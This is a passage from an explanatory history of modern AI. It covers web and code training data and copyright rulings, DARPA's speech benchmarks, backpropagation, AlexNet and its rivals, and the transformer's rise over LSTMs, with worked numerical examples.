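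Code became available in a similar way. GitHub opened in 2008 for programmers to store code and work on it together, and it was free for public code. To train Codex, a 2021 model that writes programs, OpenAI copied code from 54 million public projects on the site in May 2020 and kept 159 gigabytes of Python. Code has since become important in training models to reason.

Each of these collections had a substitute. Google researchers cleaned Common Crawl in 2019 without using Reddit, applying simple rules such as keeping only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and trained a strong model on the cleaned text. Programmers also published code on SourceForge and elsewhere. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* quotes Baack as saying that generative AI "in its current form" would probably not be possible without Common Crawl. That is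 plausible for universities and small companies, which could not easily copy billions of pages themselves, but less so for the largest developers. OpenAI had fetched its own pages for GPT-2, and Google had been copying the web since the 1990s for its search engine.

The web is much harder to replace. Publishers and universities spent years in the early 1990s compiling the British National Corpus, which contains 100 million words. GPT-3 trained on about two thousand times as much text. Scanned books and newspaper archives could have supplied part of the difference, at some expense, but they contain little casual conversation and hardly any code.

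### Was it legal to copy all this?

Most of this text is under copyright. American law allows some copying without permission under a rule called fair use. Judges decide each case by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

Google began scanning library books in 2004 so that people could search them, and authors sued the following year. A federal appeals court ruled for Google in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. By then Google had scanned more than 20 million books. The appeals court accepted the copying because search served a different purpose from reading and because Google showed only short extracts, which could hardly replace the book. The ruling did not cover training a program that can write its own books, but it gave AI developers a precedent for copying millions of whole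 works without permission.

OpenAI released GPT-3 and ChatGPT before any American court had ruled on training generative models. The first decisions on AI training came in 2025, from individual trial judges whose rulings do not bind other courts, and they pointed in different directions:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in February, the judge ruled against a start-up that had copied a legal publisher's case summaries to train a competing search tool.
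- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, and so was buying printed books and scanning them, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million. It later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, two days after the Anthropic ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

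Anthropic had also used a lawful substitute. It bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. At $20 a copy, the half a million books in its settlement would have cost $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. Large companies could have afforded that, since it is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

Asking permission from the owners of billions of web pages would have been far harder. Common Crawl argues that a right to read should include a right to "mine", or analyse text by computer. Its critics object to how it collects news articles. Many news sites send the full article to a visitor's browser, along with code that hides the text if the visitor has no subscription. PPC Land reports that Common Crawl's program never runs that code, so its archive contains millions of articles from newspapers and magazines that charge their readers.

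If Google had lost its 2015 copyright case in the United States, training on web data might have slowed, but developers could have moved some of the work abroad. Japan amended its copyright law in 2018 to permit most copying for data analysis, and in 2019 the European Union allowed commercial text mining unless the owner objects. The legal tolerance of the 2010s was contingent, because a few judges could have decided otherwise, but a stricter ruling would probably have delayed the training of large models and made it more expensive rather than stopped it.

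### One dataset, one score

Besides training data, researchers needed a way to agree on which programs worked, and for decades AI had none. DARPA gave large grants with few conditions to a few leaders of the field, and its managers often could not judge the work themselves. Koch and Peterson quote a history of one programme in which managers took their information from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" during researchers' talks.

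Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Apart from one programme in the early 1970s, it received little American funding until the mid-1980s. By then companies were also losing faith in expert systems, programs that reason from rules written by hand. DARPA needed a way to support speech research without being fooled again.

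According to Koch and Peterson, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed in 1985 that every team work on the same task and that DARPA test their programs on recordings they had not been given before. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. The researchers called this the common task framework, and one complained that it was "like being in first grade again".

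The score counted wrong words. A computer lined up the program's output with what the speaker had really said and counted the words it had replaced (S), left out (D, for deletions) or added (I, for insertions):

error rate = (S + D + I) / number of words spoken

If the speaker says "show all ships near Hawaii" and the program writes "show ships near the harbour", it left out "all", added "the" and replaced "Hawaii" with "harbour". That is three errors for five spoken words, an error rate of 60%.

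The best-known result came from the first tests. According to Koch and Peterson, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University in 1987, and the statistical approach won decisively the next year, when five more teams were invited. In DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of its March workshop that year, the Carnegie Mellon team describes more than 150 pronunciation rules and a table of permitted durations, under which an "s" should last between 50 and 250 milliseconds. BBN used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. The program learns the probabilities from recordings and then looks for the words most likely to have produced the speech it is given.

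The 1987 contest was not a fair comparison. Pallett, who ran the tests for the National Bureau of Standards, describes them in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*. BBN's system had been trained on the voices of the four speakers used to test it, which makes recognition much easier. Carnegie Mellon's system was tested on different sentences, read by ten speakers whose voices it had not been trained on. The teams had not agreed on scoring software. BBN had also written the 2,800 sentences from which the test sentences were drawn, and some of the grammars that helped the programs guess the next word had been fitted to that whole set, including the test sentences.

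DARPA and the Bureau corrected much of this. In June 1988 they used the same 300 sentences, from twelve speakers, for both kinds of system and sent every team the same scoring program. But the program still understated the errors of bad systems because it chose the alignment with the lowest penalty. In one simulation, a very poor system left out 26.9% of words, but the program reported 0.16%. For good systems the scoring error was slight.

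Better evidence that the statistical approach deserved to win is that Carnegie Mellon, which had been on the losing side, adopted it. The group had good reason to defend its rules, but by April 1988 it was reporting results from SPHINX, a new system that used hidden Markov models and could recognise speech from speakers who were not in its training data. It is harder to say whether the group would have switched without a public score, because IBM had been using similar statistical methods since the 1970s and news of them was already spreading.

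### Did benchmarks prepare the field for neural networks?

Koch and Peterson begin with the failure of early AI researchers to agree on what intelligence was or what a good theory of it should explain. In their account, contests let the field stop arguing, because a program that scored better counted as better whether or not anyone understood why. This attracted engineers and statisticians, and it gave funders a way to track progress. It also opened the field to any method that could improve the scores. When photographs, text and GPUs became cheap, neural networks gained more from them than other methods did, and researchers could see this immediately in the scores.

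The same rule then narrowed the range of research, because the safest way to get the record score a paper needs is to start from the current record holder and enlarge it. Researchers had once published learning curves, which show how accuracy grows with the number of examples and so favor programs that learn from few, but tables of final accuracy largely replaced them. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the planting of a single crop.

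Koch and Peterson support this with 45 interviews and a count of papers. The interviewees include officials who introduced the tests, scientists who competed in them and researchers at large technology companies. One interviewee, a scientist at Apple, called adding data and computation "the path of least resistance", because some improvement is guaranteed. For the count, they searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for words associated with five approaches, and estimated how often new papers on each appeared. Papers on deep learning, the name researchers had begun to use for work with many-layered neural networks, rose sharply in 2013, while papers on the other approaches stayed roughly level.

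Interviews like these are good evidence of why people made their choices but weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise, especially when the speakers are explaining, thirty years later, why a programme they helped to run succeeded. The count begins six years after the first DARPA test, so it cannot show how the field changed when the tests arrived. It also doesn't show that neural networks took researchers away from rival methods. The numbers for those methods stayed level as the field grew, so their share shrank, but they might have stayed level anyway while newcomers joined to work on neural networks.

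The history also fits a more modest claim, that neural networks pulled ahead because of data and compute, while benchmarks forced people who disliked them to notice. For about 25 years researchers competed on benchmarks without any one method taking over, and decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models each had a period in fashion. Koch and Peterson attribute this to small datasets and slow computers, which kept the methods close in accuracy. Benchmarks probably shortened the time between the first strong results and the field's change of mind, but nobody has measured by how much.

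### Donoho's alternative

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) also gives contests much of the credit, but he argues that AI advanced quickly because its researchers combined competition on public scores with shared data and shared code that others could run immediately. Without the code, people learn who won a contest but not how, as happened with some of DARPA's own contests in biometrics and with Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting what viewers would like. Without a score, thousands of people have no reason to work on the same problem. With all three, a researcher can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and post a better result.

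Without these habits, other fields have trouble repeating published work. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large attempt to repeat published psychology analyses, in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows gave the same results.

Donoho believes that other methods would have played the same part, with "different stars" in the leading roles, if neural networks had not broken through in 2012 or transformers in 2017. Earlier contests had brought great improvements in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech with older methods. Industry then spent billions on neural networks, and he thinks other methods would also have improved with as much money. He also cites later work in which a different, more easily explained design matched the winning ImageNet score of 2012.

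That design is a weak substitute in the sense used here, because nobody had it ready in 2012. Matching one score also does not show that a method would have kept improving with a thousand times more data and compute. Koch and Peterson disagree with him on this point. They hold that the rival methods could not exploit GPUs and large datasets to the same extent.

A further difficulty is CASP, a contest Donoho praises, in which biologists have competed since 1994 to predict the shapes of proteins. By his account, they followed all three habits rigorously for three decades, and their predictions improved gradually. The great jump came when Google's DeepMind entered with neural networks and a lot of computing power. Sharing and competition were evidently not enough to produce that jump, although they had given DeepMind the data to learn from and a test that outsiders would trust.

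The contests would have been easy to replace. Donoho mentions Bill Highleyman, who was sharing a dataset with other researchers in the late 1950s, and the biologists started CASP without prompting from DARPA. Shared code is harder to assess, because it became normal only gradually, but it seems to have mattered more for the first acceleration than for the second. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the design, size and training data of GPT-4, and several competitors became similarly secretive about their best models, yet measured progress sped up soon afterwards.

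## Did the return of neural networks depend on a few people in 2012?

By 2012, anyone with about a thousand dollars could buy two fast graphics cards, and any research group could download ImageNet. A supervisor and two students at the University of Toronto used both to train AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Within two years, most researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with pictures, had switched to neural networks. Many histories of modern AI begin with AlexNet, but its training method was decades old and other groups were also using it, so the return of neural networks may have depended less on these three people than those histories suggest.

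### Backpropagation, step by step

Backpropagation is the procedure that works out which way to adjust each connection during training. Take a network with two inputs, two units in a middle or "hidden" layer, called A and B, and one output. The inputs are 1 and 2. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strengths of its connections:

A = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1

B = 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

output = 2 × A − 0.5 × B = 1

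If the right answer is 2, the output is too low by 1, so the program gives the output unit an error signal of +1. It then works backwards. The connection from A to the output has a strength of 2, so raising A slightly would raise the output by twice as much, and A gets a signal of 1 × 2 = +2. The connection from B has a strength of −0.5, so B gets a signal of −0.5, which means B should fall.

The program then changes each connection by the product of three numbers: the signal of the unit it leads to, the value that passed along it, and a small number called the learning rate, here 0.01.

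| Connection | Old strength | Signal × value | Change | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 0.5 | 2 × 1 | +0.02 | 0.52 |
| Second input to A | 0.25 | 2 × 2 | +0.04 | 0.29 |
| First input to B | 1 | −0.5 × 1 | −0.005 | 0.995 |
| Second input to B | 0.5 | −0.5 × 2 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| A to output | 2 | 1 × 1 | +0.01 | 2.01 |
| B to output | −0.5 | 1 × 2 | +0.02 | −0.48 |

With the new strengths, the same inputs give an output of about 1.26, a quarter of the way to the right answer. The program repeats this for other examples, usually many thousands of times.

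In a deeper network, the signals continue back through the layers by one rule:

signal of a unit = slope × sum of (connection strength × signal) over all the units it feeds

The slope is how strongly the unit's output responds to a small change in its total, and it is 1 throughout this example. Going backwards through the network takes about as much arithmetic as going forwards. Testing each connection separately instead, by altering it and running the network again to see whether the answer improves, would take six extra runs here and 60 million for AlexNet.

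Several people worked out backpropagation before it became famous. It applies the chain rule from calculus, and engineers were using versions of it on control problems in the early 1960s. According to Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient form in 1970 without mentioning neural networks, and Paul Werbos applied it to them in 1981. Yann LeCun published a related method in 1985. Most researchers learned backpropagation from Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They cited LeCun's paper and stressed that the hidden units come to represent useful new features of the data, which simpler methods could not do. Without the 1986 paper the algorithm would still have existed, though fewer people might have tried it.

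Backpropagation disappointed its supporters on networks with many layers. The units of the time usually had an S-shaped response, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), whose slope is never more than a quarter. Unless strong connections make up for it, ten such layers shrink the signal at least a millionfold, so the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, analysed the problem in 1991.

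### The unpopular years

Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972, three years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that many readers took as proof that such networks were hopeless. He recalls in *Neural Net Worth*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people thought he was "just completely crazy". He worked at four research institutions between 1976 and 1986. LeCun discovered him through a paper Hinton wrote in coded language to get around the taboo on neural networks. LeCun then spent about a year in Hinton's Toronto laboratory before moving in 1988 to Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

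At Bell Labs, LeCun built networks that read handwritten digits, and Yoshua Bengio worked with him there in the early 1990s. By the mid-1990s, banks were using the networks to process cheques. According to a history by the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. Neural networks were therefore in commercial use during years that many accounts describe as an AI winter.

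Neural networks did much worse on larger and more complicated pictures, and researchers had reasonable grounds for abandoning them. Training changes a network in small steps to reduce its error, and many theorists expected it to get stuck where no small change would help but the error was still far above the minimum. On MNIST, the standard test of handwritten digits, Cireşan and colleagues recall that plain networks always seemed to lose to more complex methods. Many of those methods used support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes of examples and come with better mathematical guarantees. A standing joke was that having "neural networks" in the title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. LeCun now says that training rarely gets stuck this way in large networks, and that researchers were persuaded by experiments rather than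 theorems.

Hinton had some help from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which pays for researchers at different universities to work together. He told CIFAR that he came to Canada in 1987 partly because it offered him a fellowship. CIFAR (2024) recounts that in 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others successfully proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years and LeCun joined early on. The members met regularly, including before a yearly conference in Vancouver. In the University of Toronto's *AM Turing Award given to Hinton*, Hinton calls these "very important meetings" where a small group discussed unpublished ideas.

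The programme's best-known technical idea was pre-training. A network first learned from unlabelled examples, one layer at a time, and backpropagation then adjusted all the layers together. A 2006 paper by Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov revived interest in deep networks with this method. But the plain networks that broke the handwriting record in 2010 did not use pre-training, and neither did the basic version of AlexNet. If CIFAR's support was important to what happened in 2012, it probably helped by keeping a group of people together and making the subject respectable enough for students to choose.

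Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, kept working on neural networks without CIFAR. In 1997 he and Hochreiter published long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in a way that keeps error signals from fading. A Swiss innovation agency partly funded the laboratory's 2010 record in handwriting recognition, through a project on filling in forms. Neural network research would have survived somewhere without the Canadian programme, although Toronto might not have had two students with the right skills in 2012.

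### What AlexNet was

One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, persuaded the other, Alex Krizhevsky, to try a neural network on ImageNet. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Krizhevsky had already written a CUDA program for training networks on GPUs to recognize the small pictures in CIFAR-10. He extended it to run on several GPUs and trained the new network in his bedroom at his parents' house. In the University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved*, Hinton says that "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work."

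*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 650,000 units and 60 million parameters, or connection strengths. Its first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of parameters, called filters, across the picture, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere. Because each filter is reused at every position, the first layer needs only about 35,000 parameters for its 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. All five convolutional layers together have about 2.3 million parameters. The other 58 million or so are in three fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. A layer's size is a poor guide to its importance, because removing any of the middle convolutional layers made the network's first guess wrong about 2% more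 often.

The last layer has 1,000 units, one for each category in the contest. The program converts their totals z into probabilities:

probability of category i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_1000))

Training raises the probability of the right category and lowers the others.

The network was too large for the memory of one graphics card, so Krizhevsky put half of its units on each of two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the 1.2 million pictures.

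Much of this would have been familiar to LeCun, whose networks already combined backpropagation with convolutional layers in the late 1980s. Kunihiko Fukushima had introduced convolutional layers in Japan in 1979. LeCun's document-reading network of 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, and AlexNet had one more layer and a thousand times as many parameters. Understanding AI points out that no chip of the early 1990s was as powerful as a 2012 GPU, and that collecting enough labelled pictures would have been hugely expensive.

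A network of that size needed some newer techniques. Krizhevsky and his co-authors thought the most important was the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative totals with zero. Its slope is 1 for positive totals, so the error signal does not fade there. In one test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with these units reached a given accuracy six times faster than one with S-shaped units. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without these units.

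The other main difficulty was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning what they have in common. AlexNet had 50 parameters for every training picture. To reduce overfitting, its makers used dropout, which Hinton's group had recently developed. For each example, dropout switched off each unit in two fully connected layers with a probability of one half, so that no unit could depend on particular others. They also trained the network on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the pictures, an older technique that gave 2,048 versions of each.

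The contest counted an answer as correct if the right category was among a program's five best guesses.

| 2012 entry | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Runner-up, an average of several classifiers | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Average of five such networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

Most accounts quote the last figure. It slightly overstates how well the design performed, because two of the seven networks had been trained on about 15 million labelled pictures, while the contest supplied 1.2 million. The average of the other five networks was still almost ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up.

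### How the field and Google responded

Krizhevsky presented the results at a conference in Florence that October. Afterwards LeCun called them "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Other researchers wondered whether anyone else could reproduce the result, and whether such a network could also find objects within a picture, rather than only name its main subject. By late 2013 a group at Berkeley had adapted the approach to finding objects and set a record on that task too. By 2015, with better hardware, more layers and other improvements, convolutional networks had cut the error rate by a further factor of three.

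Hinton and his students formed a company with no product and offered it for sale. Within months Google bought it for $44 million, or nearly $15 million per person. The price suggests that Google thought people who knew how to train these networks were scarce, since the published method was free and the graphics cards were cheap. Hinton worked at Google for the next ten years while keeping his post in Toronto.

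According to the University of Toronto, very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. This account fits the sharp rise in deep-learning papers in 2013 that Koch and Peterson found, but it leaves out speech recognition, where the change had begun earlier.

### Who else was close?

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier systems that had some of AlexNet's features. In 2005 Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard explained how GPUs could help with large machine-learning problems and trained a small network on one. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a GPU in 2006. By 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford had trained a network with 100 million parameters on a GPU, more parameters than AlexNet had. But that network learned from unlabelled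 data, and its makers mainly wanted to show how fast it could be trained, so it gave vision researchers little reason to abandon their own methods.

The laboratory in Lugano came closest. For their 2010 record in handwriting recognition, Cireşan and colleagues trained networks with up to nine hidden layers and 12 million parameters, using ordinary backpropagation without convolution or pre-training. Before each pass through the training set, they stretched and twisted the digits slightly, so they rarely trained a network on the same image twice. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

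In 2011 the same laboratory ran convolutional networks on GPUs in a contest to recognise German traffic signs. By Schmidhuber's account, the networks' error rate was half that of people, a third that of the next best neural network and a sixth that of the best non-neural method. He counts eight contest wins by his team between 2009 and 2012, beginning with three for reading connected handwriting with LSTM. So deep networks had been winning public contests with secret test data for three years before AlexNet.

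Schmidhuber also writes that Toronto, Stanford and Google adopted his group's methods. He is a party to that dispute and describes himself as "obsessed with proper credit assignment". The AlexNet paper cites the Lugano group's work and describes its design as "somewhat similar" to theirs. It also cites an unpublished 2010 manuscript by Krizhevsky on convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, so he was working on the problem before the Lugano group's 2011 papers. The two groups seem to have developed much of the method in parallel while reading each other's work. At least two groups could train deep convolutional networks on GPUs by 2011.

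Vision researchers could dismiss the earlier wins because the tasks were small. An MNIST digit has 784 greyscale pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, while AlexNet took in about 150,000 numbers for each photograph and chose from 1,000 categories. One sceptic had told Hinton that neural networks would have to succeed on the realistic pictures that vision researchers used. ImageNet supplied such pictures, and anyone could enter its contest.

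Google's researchers had also trained the billion-connection network that learned from YouTube frames to sort ImageNet pictures into about 20,000 categories. It was right 15.8% of the time, a relative improvement of 70% on the best earlier result. They published the result before the 2012 contest, but few university groups could repeat an experiment on that scale.

### Speech recognition changed first

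Most speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, in which a separate statistical model scored how well each brief slice of sound fitted each hidden state. Hinton's group and others replaced that statistical model with a deep neural network and kept the rest of the system. In 2009 Li Deng, Dong Yu and Hinton held a workshop on the approach. In 2011 a group at Microsoft reported that it had cut the share of wrong words on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%.

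That is a reduction of about a third, similar to the 31% by which a single AlexNet model beat the runner-up in the ImageNet contest. In 2012, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly published a paper favouring deep networks. Sevilla and colleagues take the paper as a sign that this view had become dominant in speech recognition by early 2012, months before the ImageNet result.

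Large companies would therefore have been investing in neural networks even if nobody had entered one in the 2012 contest. This doesn't show that Hinton was replaceable, because he was involved in both breakthroughs. The work in Lugano is better evidence that deep learning could have spread without him.

### 2010 or 2012?

Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as the start of what they call the Deep Learning Era, partly because of these speech and handwriting results. They estimated the compute used to train 123 well-known systems since 1952 and found that it doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months after that.

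The compute figures do not establish whether the deep learning era began in 2010 or 2012. Training compute doubles every 5.6 months if the era starts in 2010 and every 5.7 months if it starts in 2012, and only seven systems in the fitted data date from the two years in between. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" acknowledges that there is no sudden jump. Some of its other evidence is imprecise. One of its examples of an early model as large as AlexNet is the Viola-Jones face detector of 2001, which combines many simple tests of brightness and is not a neural network.

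The date of neural networks' return depends on whether a historian means when the method worked or when it was widely adopted. Several groups knew by 2010 that it worked, but most vision researchers adopted it only after 2012.

### A smaller or later shock

If Krizhevsky had said no, another group would probably have entered a GPU-trained convolutional network before long, because the contest ran every year and GPUs kept getting faster. The AlexNet paper predicted better results simply from "waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". But Krizhevsky and his co-authors had taken unusual care over details. They found that spreading the network over two GPUs lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, balancing the outputs of neighbouring filters lowered it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised those outputs lowered it by 0.3. Without these refinements, a single network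 might have had an error rate of about 21%, although such gains rarely add up exactly.

That would still have beaten the runner-up by five points. Other methods in the contest had improved by about two points since 2010. Without rectified units or dropout, the lead would probably have been smaller still. Sceptics could then have treated the network as one more competitive method and waited another year to see whether it kept improving.

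Speech researchers switched to neural networks gradually, over about three years from the 2009 workshop to the joint paper of 2012, without any single result as dramatic as AlexNet. Computer vision researchers took one or two years after Florence. If they had started from a weaker result in 2013 or 2014 and moved at the pace of speech researchers, most of them would have switched around 2016 or 2017, two to four years later than they did. The delay probably wouldn't have been much longer than that, because by then they would also have had the example of speech recognition.

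A longer delay would have required all the surviving groups to give up in the 1990s. The papers on backpropagation and convolution would still have been available, but much of the skill of training networks was informal. Krizhevsky, for example, adjusted the learning rate by hand, dividing it by ten whenever progress stalled. Newcomers with GPUs and ImageNet would have had to rediscover many such techniques, and might have concluded, as others had, that deep networks did not work.

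Even a short delay could have changed who led the field. Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, and the purchase gave Google an early lead in hiring. Without AlexNet, companies might have looked first to Schmidhuber's lab in Lugano, since the start-up DeepMind had hired four of his former students and postdoctoral researchers by 2013. They might also have built on the speech groups at Microsoft and IBM. The 2012 entry probably mattered more to the careers and companies that followed than to the eventual success of neural networks.

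## Why did the transformer displace its rivals?

Researchers first turned to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network (LSTM) for text. By the mid-2010s it was the leading design for most language work, and in 2016 Google Translate switched to it. A year later a group at Google published the transformer, and by 2020 nearly every leading language model used it. The two designs differ most in how well they use a chip during training.

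### One word after another

An LSTM takes in a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory, which is a list of numbers, from each word to the next. (Real systems use tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) At every word it updates each number in the memory:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

The factors f and i lie between 0 and 1. The network computes them from the current word and its own output at the previous word. In "the keys to the cabinet are", it has to store the fact that "keys" is plural until it reaches the verb. If it stores a 1 at "keys" and f is 0.9 at each of the next three words, 0.73 remains when it has to choose between "is" and "are". After 50 words at that rate, only 0.005 would remain. Training adjusts the network so that it keeps f close to 1 when it will need the information later.

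An LSTM's forget and input gates depend on the previous output, so the program can't start on the fourth word before it has finished the third. A 1,000-word passage takes 1,000 consecutive steps, plus another 1,000 to send the error signals back during training, however many arithmetic units the chip has. Programmers can keep a GPU busier by training on many passages at once, but the chip has to store intermediate results for all of them and runs out of memory when the passages are long.

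### Attention

A transformer connects words directly, through a calculation called attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write it as:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at that word, the key describes what information the word can supply, and the value is the information itself. Q, K and V are matrices of the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and d is the length of a query. Softmax, which AlexNet also used for its 1,000 categories, turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

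Suppose a model has read "Anna lost her" and must predict the next word. Knowing whom "her" refers to would help. Let the query for "her" be (2, 0, 1, 0), so that d is 4 and √d is 2. The score is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the query and the key.

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
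| lost | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| her | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The network multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives (0.91, 0.33) as the new description of "her". Two thirds of the weight falls on "Anna". If "Anna" had come 500 words earlier, its information would still have reached "her" in one step, without fading. The formula does not account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a position code to each word.

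No row of this calculation depends on the result of another row, so the chip can work on all three words at once. During training the program already has the whole text, so in a single pass it can practise predicting the second word from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. To keep later words out of a prediction, the program sets their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Processing words in parallel saves time only when the text already exists, so a transformer still writes new text one word at a time.

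An attention layer compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the arithmetic for those comparisons. For short sentences, this is still less arithmetic than a recurrent layer such as an LSTM's needs. With 50 tokens, each represented by 512 numbers, the attention layer needs roughly 50 × 50 × 512, or 1.3 million, operations, while the recurrent layer needs roughly 50 × 512 × 512, or 13 million. Attention needs more once the number of tokens exceeds the number of numbers representing each token.

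### Translation at Google

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks for machine translation. In 2014 researchers at Google used one recurrent network (an LSTM) to compress a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and another to produce a translation from that list. Translation quality fell on long sentences, and a group in Montreal added attention so that the second network could draw on every word of the original. Saphra, Cho and colleagues recount in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) that neural systems swept the yearly translation contests within two years of these advances.

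The Google paper "Attention Is All You Need" credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to drop the recurrent network and keep only attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin with building the first working models, and Noam Shazeer with proposing the form of attention shown above. Two rival systems, ByteNet from DeepMind and ConvS2S from Facebook, also avoided recurrence. They used convolution to process all positions at once, but distant words could then affect each other only through several layers.

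Schmidhuber traces the idea to 1991, when he described a network that learned to rewrite the connection strengths of a second network as it read. In 2021 he and two colleagues showed that the arithmetic matches attention without the softmax. But nobody had published this equivalence when the Google group designed the transformer, and the group started from the attention that machine translation systems already used. The 1991 network is therefore better evidence that the idea was within reach than that Schmidhuber's work led to the transformer.

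The translation results were strong. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the short runs of words it shares with human translations, and these are the scores from English to German:

| System | Design | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, from Google | LSTMs with attention | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| ConvS2S, from Facebook | Convolution with attention | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
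| Small transformer | Attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Large transformer | Attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

In "Attention Is All You Need", the small transformer beat GNMT, Google's earlier recurrent system, at English-to-German translation with a seventh of the training compute. At English-to-French, only the large transformer beat GNMT. These compute figures are based on chip time, so the large transformer's 2.3 × 10^19 operations is 3.5 days on eight GPUs at 9.5 trillion operations a second each. A design that keeps the chips busier finishes the same work sooner and therefore gets a lower figure.

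Some of the gain came from better training methods. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) applied the newer techniques to a recurrent network, which then beat the transformer in both language pairs. Two of the transformer's inventors, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, worked on the study. But *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes that the new recurrent network sacrificed computing efficiency for quality, and that it borrowed the transformer's practice of running several attention calculations in parallel. So in 2018 a recurrent network could match the transformer at translating sentences, but it took longer to train.

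The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was clearer on longer texts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained both kinds of network at OpenAI on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size did, but they did worse on later tokens, where there was more earlier text to use. The LSTMs were a side experiment and probably received less tuning, but one would expect this pattern if an LSTM's memory of earlier text fades.

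### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her earliest example is the analytical engine, the programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s. He could not get parts made precisely enough, and others rediscovered his ideas a century later. Software can have the same effect. LISP and Prolog, the favourite languages of AI researchers until the 1990s, suited expert systems but were awkward for neural networks.

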